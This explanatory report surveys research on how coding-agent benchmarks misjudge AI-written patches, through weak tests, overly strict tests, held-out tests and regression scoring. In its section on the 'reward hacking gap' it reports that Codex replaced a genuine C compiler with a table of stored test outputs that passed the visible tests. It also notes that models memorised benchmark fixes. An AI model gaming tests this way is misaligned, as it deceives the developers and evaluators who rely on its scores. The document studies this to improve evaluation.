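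One of the 68 patches changed how Django, a web framework, encodes session data. An existing function apparently could not decode the result. Django had a test for that function, but the benchmark did not run the file containing it.

Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff to find mistakes that none of the developers' tests could catch. It applies differential testing to two patches for the same issue, using the developers' fix as the standard.

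PatchDiff runs the project's tests and traces the calls that lead to code changed by either patch. It selects up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that lead to this code. For each function, it gives a language model both patches, the surrounding code and an example of the calls. The model then writes tests that should pass on one patch and fail on the other. PatchDiff runs each promising test 20 times on each patch, and keeps only those that pass every time on one patch and fail at least once on the other.

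PatchDiff found 260 patches (29.6%) that behaved differently from the developers' fixes. Running all the developers' tests would have missed 215 of them. But a patch can behave differently and still be right, so the researchers examined 77 of the 260 by hand.

| Judgement | Patches |
|---|---|
| Wrong: broke existing behaviour | 11 |
| Wrong: fixed only part of the issue | 6 |
| Wrong: included an unrelated change in behaviour | 3 |
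| Wrong: contained an obvious coding error | 2 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Impossible to decide | 51 |

The 22 wrong patches are 28.6% of the sample. Wang and colleagues applied that rate to all 260 and added the patches that only the developers' tests had caught. They estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong, and that these patches inflated the tools' scores by just over 6 points on average.

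That estimate treats every undecided patch as correct. If all 51 were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. The researchers could not decide because the issues didn't specify the correct behavior. One issue, for the plotting library Matplotlib, was a request for a way to save figures without a crash. A saved figure could still access its drawing surface after being reloaded with the developers' patch, but not with the agent's. The issue didn't specify whether a reloaded figure should have that access.

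One of the 11 patches that broke existing behaviour clearly removed functionality. SymPy, a mathematics library, rejects points with imaginary coordinates. When users turned off automatic evaluation, it also rejected ordinary points. The developers corrected the check, but the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. This solved the reported problem but also let through points with imaginary coordinates. The benchmark's tests for the issue included no such points.

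The three tools solved at most 62.2% of the tasks, so the rates may not hold for stronger agents. One researcher did most of the manual judging and consulted a second only on uncertain cases.

### Adding tests to the benchmark

PatchDiff needs a person to judge each difference. A benchmark can avoid repeating that work by adding stronger tests once and running them on every patch. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to do this for all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

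GPT-5 first writes tests from the issue, the developers' fix and the tests that came with that fix. It then rewrites any tests that depend on how the developers happened to write their code. The system then finds the lines that affect the changed lines or depend on them, and asks for tests that run any of those lines not yet covered.

In the other stage, which uses mutation, GPT-5 writes altered versions of the developers' fix that still pass the original tests. Three language models vote on whether each version is equivalent to the fix. If a wrong version passes the new tests, GPT-5 adds a test that rejects it. If an equivalent version fails, GPT-5 loosens the tests it failed.

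Yu and colleagues ran the stronger tests on 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the leaderboard at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.8%). On average, scores fell by 14.6 points. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place, and the agent that had been second now led with 65.4%.

The table shows how much each stage contributed.

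| Tests | Tasks on which they rejected a passing patch | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's initial tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| With tests for lines that had not run | 198 | 11.3 points |
| With tests from the mutation stage | 251 | 14.6 points |

Checking the tests against wrong versions of the code helped much more than having them run more of the code, which helped only a little. This is presumably because a test can run a faulty line without checking its result.

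Harder tasks did not have better tests. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that requires larger code changes. The best agent at the time scored 45.9% on it. The stronger tests rejected patches that had passed the original tests on 97 of the 150 tasks, and scores fell by 16.5 points on average.

Some of the 2,184 rejected patches may have been correct. Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks checked for details of the developers' fix that the issue did not require. They corrected these tests before calculating the results. If they had left out all 53 tasks instead, the tests would have rejected 1,683 patches (15.2%).

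Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The developers' fix converted the password to text, but patches from 25 agents did not, so those patches would fail if the password were a number. Yu and colleagues count them as wrong because the other program accepts only text. But their summary of the issue does not mention numeric passwords, so the verdict depends on whether Django was required to support such passwords.

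Wang and colleagues left two thirds of their sample undecided because of questions like this, while Yu and colleagues gave every patch a verdict. This may partly explain why Yu and colleagues' rate is nearly twice as high, although the two studies also examined different agents. Both rates are large compared with the differences between leading agents, whose original scores were often less than a point apart.

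### Incomplete fixes and lost behaviour

Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches. They classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, which handled the main case but missed others. The remaining 18 had wrong data types, mishandled limits or other mistakes.

One incomplete fix was meant to make SymPy preserve a user's specialised version of a class that represents permutations. The agent changed the code that creates these objects directly but overlooked other functions that create them, so those functions still returned the ordinary version. The original tests missed this because they created objects only in the common ways.

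The study has no category for lost behaviour, so it can't show how many of the 2,184 patches removed something that used to work. Such a patch could appear under logic errors or several other headings. In the PatchDiff sample, 11 of the 22 wrong patches broke existing behaviour and 6 were incomplete. But 22 patches are too few for a precise estimate, and breaking a feature doesn't always mean removing it.

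Wang and colleagues also examined why the 77 patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes. In 21 cases, the agent had changed something the developers left alone, and in only 4 it had omitted one of their changes. Most of the others implemented the same change differently or took an unrelated approach. A reviewer should therefore look beyond the requested change, because an unnecessary edit can damage a working feature.

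### Held-out tests that combine features

Most SWE-bench tasks involve a small change to an existing program, but an agent building a whole program usually needs some tests to work with, and those can't also provide an independent score. *Held-out tests* provide one because the agent never sees them or their results. The agent's own tests are a poor substitute, since their results only weakly predicted the hidden test results in FEATUREARC.

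*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 30 tasks, ranging from a data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification, starter code made of stubs, and an average of 59 visible tests that mostly check one feature each. After the agent finishes, an average of 93 held-out tests check the features in combination. In the database task, for example, visible tests check separately that the program can join tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might use all three in one query.

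The score is the difference between the two pass rates:

*gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate*

One program for the database task passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Each feature worked alone, but the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables.

The refund program could fail in the same way. Suppose an agent writes correct helpers but calls two of them in the wrong order:

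```python
def refund(order, requested):
    check_age(order)
    amount = deduct_fee(requested)
    amount = cap(order, amount)
    write_audit(order, amount)
    email_customer(order, amount)
    return amount
```

One visible test checks that `deduct_fee` turns 100 into 90, and another checks that `cap` reduces a refund request of 150 to 100 for an order of 100. Both pass. But the program deducts the fee before applying the cap, so a customer who paid 100 and asks for 150 receives 100 instead of 90. Only a test that runs the whole refund can catch this error.

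The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored on average roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones, across three ways of organising its work.

The gap tended to be larger for bigger programs. Zhao and colleagues measured size by the number of lines in a reference solution and found that the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. But the fit was weak, with an R² of 0.21, so size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. The 27-point figure describes how bad the worst runs tend to get and is a poor basis for predicting the gap in any particular program.

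### Whether the gap measures reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the *reward hacking gap*. They take a positive gap to show that the agent has optimised its score on the visible tests beyond its real compliance with the specification. They argue that the held-out tests add no new requirements, so a genuine implementation should pass both sets.

In one example, Codex had to write a C compiler, which translates C programs into instructions a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

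Earlier in the same run, the agent had built a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. AIDE, the search program that managed the run, chose the table because it passed more of the visible tests. Anyone who generates several versions of a program and keeps the one that passes the most visible tests could make the same mistake.

But Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits like this were rare, and that features that didn't work together were much more common. They say the agent in the database example was not deliberately gaming the tests. Agents may instead have tried to build the whole program and failed to combine its parts.

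Ordinary mistakes are enough to produce a gap between visible and held-out test scores. Suppose each feature has an independent 5% chance of containing a fault that its own visible test misses but any test combining it with other features would reveal. Every visible test would pass, but a held-out test that uses three features would pass 86% of the time (0.95³), and one that uses ten would pass 60% of the time. If larger programs combine more features, the gap would grow with program size even if no agent took a shortcut.

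To help separate the explanations, Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set. If agents had neglected combinations only because nothing rewarded them, the gap should have shrunk. In the database task it fell from 35 points to 9, although that task has only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth 9 points. In the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and in several others it hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues concluded that some combinations are simply difficult to implement.

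Weaker models had larger gaps, but that fits both explanations. A weaker model may be less able to combine features, and may also be more likely to take a shortcut when it fails to.

A C compiler written by Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't fit either explanation well. Claude wrote its 186,000 lines under human supervision, using a different set of tests. When Zhao and colleagues later ran their own SpecBench tests on the compiler, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Claude couldn't have gamed the visible tests, because nobody had used them to develop the compiler. The compiler also handled combinations of features well, passing over 97% of the combined tests that used valid programs.

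Most of the compiler's failures came from a group of 61 held-out tests that check whether it rejects invalid programs. For example, it accepted a call that passed three values to a function with two inputs. The tests used to develop it contained only valid programs, so they didn't reveal the missing checks. Zhao and colleagues still call this reward hacking, because the developers had optimised the compiler for an incomplete set of tests. By that definition, any missing feature that the visible tests don't catch could count as reward hacking, whether or not the agent exploited anything.

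It is safer to treat the gap as a measure of how far the visible tests overestimate the program. The cause still matters for choosing a remedy, as it did in *Building to the Test*, where agents passed every test with code that bypassed the library they were asked to build. Hiding the expected outputs would stop an agent from building a lookup table, but it wouldn't help an agent that can't make grouping and joining work together.

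The gap can also be misleading on its own. A program that fails every test has a gap of 0, while the genuine compiler had a gap of 10. Someone choosing between agents should compare their held-out scores first and use the gap to judge how much to trust the visible scores.

### Tests that reject correct work

A stricter test isn't always better, because it may require something the agent had no way of knowing. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, which it had helped create, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*).

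OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed. According to a summary by Whale Alert, 59.4% of them were flawed. In 35.5%, the tests required specific function names that the task description did not give. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for unrelated features from other pull requests. A correct patch could easily fail either kind of test.

These percentages don't apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI chose 138 that were difficult for models. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, about 16% of the benchmark, so many of a high-scoring agent's remaining failures could be due to faults in the tests.

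Leaked answers make the problem worse. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that models from three companies, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had memorised some of the developers' fixes. A model that remembers a fix can use a function name that the description leaves out, while an equally capable model that has never seen the fix would have to guess it.

SWE-bench Pro had similar faults. According to OpenAI, pass rates on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the audit found tasks that were too strict, too vague or misleading, and that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

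If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of them. It may have guessed or known what the tests required. The Decoder adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Errors from weak tests and overly strict tests can also cancel out. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks correctly. Strict tests reject 12 of its correct patches, and weak tests accept 12 of its 40 wrong ones. The benchmark reports the correct score of 60%, but a fifth of the patches it counts as solved are wrong. Fixing only the weak tests would lower the score to 48%, and fixing only the strict ones would raise it to 72%, so anyone repairing a benchmark has to look for both kinds of fault.

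### Checking a stricter test against several correct solutions

Teams that strengthen a test often confirm that it passes on a correct program and fails on a faulty one. This check can't show whether the test would reject other correct programs.

Suppose the shop wants to strengthen the benchmark task about missing email addresses, so that deleting the email no longer counts as a solution. Here are two possible tests:

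```python
def test_uses_email_helper():
    with patch("refunds.email_customer") as helper:
        refund(order_without_address, 100)
    helper.assert_called_once()

def test_customer_receives_email():
    mailer.sent.clear()
    refund(recent_order, 100)
    assert mailer.sent == [(recent_order.email, 90)]
```

The developers fixed the issue by making `email_customer` stop early if there is no address. Another correct solution checks for the address in `refund` and calls `email_customer` only if there is one.

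| Program | `test_uses_email_helper` | `test_customer_receives_email` |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' fix | Passes | Passes |
| Address check in `refund` | Fails | Passes |
| Email deleted | Fails | Fails |

Both tests look equally good when judged only by the developers' fix and the deletion. The other correct solution shows that `test_uses_email_helper` checks where the developers put their code, which the shop never specified.

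The same thing happened in *SWE-ABS*. One issue was a crash in pytest, a testing tool, when it displayed certain data. The developers' fix also happened to limit the displayed text to 42 characters. GPT-5's new tests required that limit, so they would have rejected a patch that stopped the crash but displayed more text. The system was designed to loosen such tests, but people still had to find and correct those that remained.

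One or two extra solutions may not be enough to reveal that a test rejects correct code. If a test would reject 20% of correct solutions, three solutions chosen independently would all pass it 51% of the time (0.8³). Reducing that chance below 5% would take 14 solutions. Solutions by the same model may resemble one another, so they may provide less evidence than this calculation suggests.

Patches by different agents are a convenient source of variety, but someone first has to confirm that they are correct, or the team might loosen a good test to accommodate a bad patch. Tracing each expected result to the specification helps with this. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, Rehan (2026) makes it a rule that test writers should not write a test unless they can cite the clause that requires its result. The rule would exclude pytest's 42 characters, but it works only if the specification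 is complete.

### Measuring old behaviour after a change

SWE-bench marks each patch as simply pass or fail, so a patch that breaks one old test gets the same score as one that breaks hundreds. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026), a different project with the same abbreviation, used the pass-to-pass tests to measure how much each patch broke. The study ran a small version of Qwen3-Coder, which works on consumer hardware, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model's patches failed 562 of 9,245 pass-to-pass tests (6.1%).

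When the model received instructions to write tests first and a map of which tests related to which files, its patches failed 155 of 8,536 tests (1.8%). With the instructions but no map, they failed 799 of 8,040 (9.9%). Alonso and colleagues concluded that agents benefit more from knowing which tests to run than from being told how to work.

The totals depend heavily on a few tasks. Without the map or instructions, three patches broke every pass-to-pass test for their tasks, and two of those patches account for 402 of the 562 failures. If those two tasks are excluded from both results, the failure rates are almost equal, at 1.8% without the map and 1.7% with it. The share of patches that broke at least one old test was about 30% without the map or instructions and 33% with both. The map may have prevented a few very large failures, but the experiment doesn't show that it made smaller ones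 less common. Counting both the failed tests and the patches that caused them shows the difference.

Pass-to-pass tests work when the requirements stay the same. If the specification changes, some old tests should fail, and counting them would penalise an agent for doing what it was asked. Rehan's method deals with this by separating the old behaviour that must survive from the behaviour the new specification replaces.

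Rehan studied *prompts*, the written instructions that control an AI assistant, not program code. One prompt was for a customer-service assistant that must verify a person's identity before it changes an account. A coding agent revised the prompt until it passed a set of visible tests. The specification then changed, for example by adding a way to report abuse. The agent started from the old prompt and saw only visible tests for the new version. Afterwards, Rehan ran the old tests that still applied, which the agent had not seen while making the revision:

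*regression score = old tests that still apply and pass / old tests that still apply*

The same calculation works for code. Suppose the shop extends its refund limit from 30 days to 60, and an agent makes that change but also empties `write_audit`. The old suite contains the four original tests and two added tests that check the contents of the audit log and the email. The test that checks that the shop refuses a refund on a 45-day-old order no longer applies, which leaves five. The audit test fails, so the score is 4 out of 5, or 80%. Without the two added tests, all three remaining tests would pass and the score would be 100%, even though the audit log had stopped working.

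Rehan reports an average regression score of 97.2% across four assistants, but that average excludes the 5 of 12 attempts to update a prompt in which the agent never produced a version that passed all the visible tests. The seven successful prompts passed an average of 78% of the hidden tests for the new specification, so they preserved old behaviour better than they met the new requirements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the tests and the prompts and ran the assistants, and Rehan did not try any other model.

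An average regression score also gives every test equal weight. If a new version passes 35 of 36 old tests, it scores 97% whether it has lost a minor message or the identity check. Teams using this score should therefore list the failed tests beside it and match each one to an item on their behaviour list.
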